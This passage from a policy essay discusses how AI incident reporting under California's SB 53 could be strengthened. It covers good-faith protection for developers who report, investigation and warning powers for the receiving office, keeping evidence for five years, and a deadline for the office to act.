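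Fear of punishment may still deter developers from reporting. Aviation regulators protect people from some penalties if they report their own mistakes. LawAI suggests a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith. Full immunity would go too far if it let a company escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it.

The California office that receives incident reports needs more authority as well as more reports. SB 53 requires little beyond a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and it does not let the office demand a technical investigation or warn other developers. LawAI proposes adding both powers and requiring companies to keep the evidence for five years. Bommasani and colleagues add that reports could help regulators use powers they already have, so not every new danger would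 need a new law.

SB 53 also sets a deadline for the developer but none for the office that receives the report. The same lack of a deadline let Hejlik's request lapse at Quantico. A reporting law could give the office, for example, 30 days to open an investigation, warn other developers, or close the case with written reasons.
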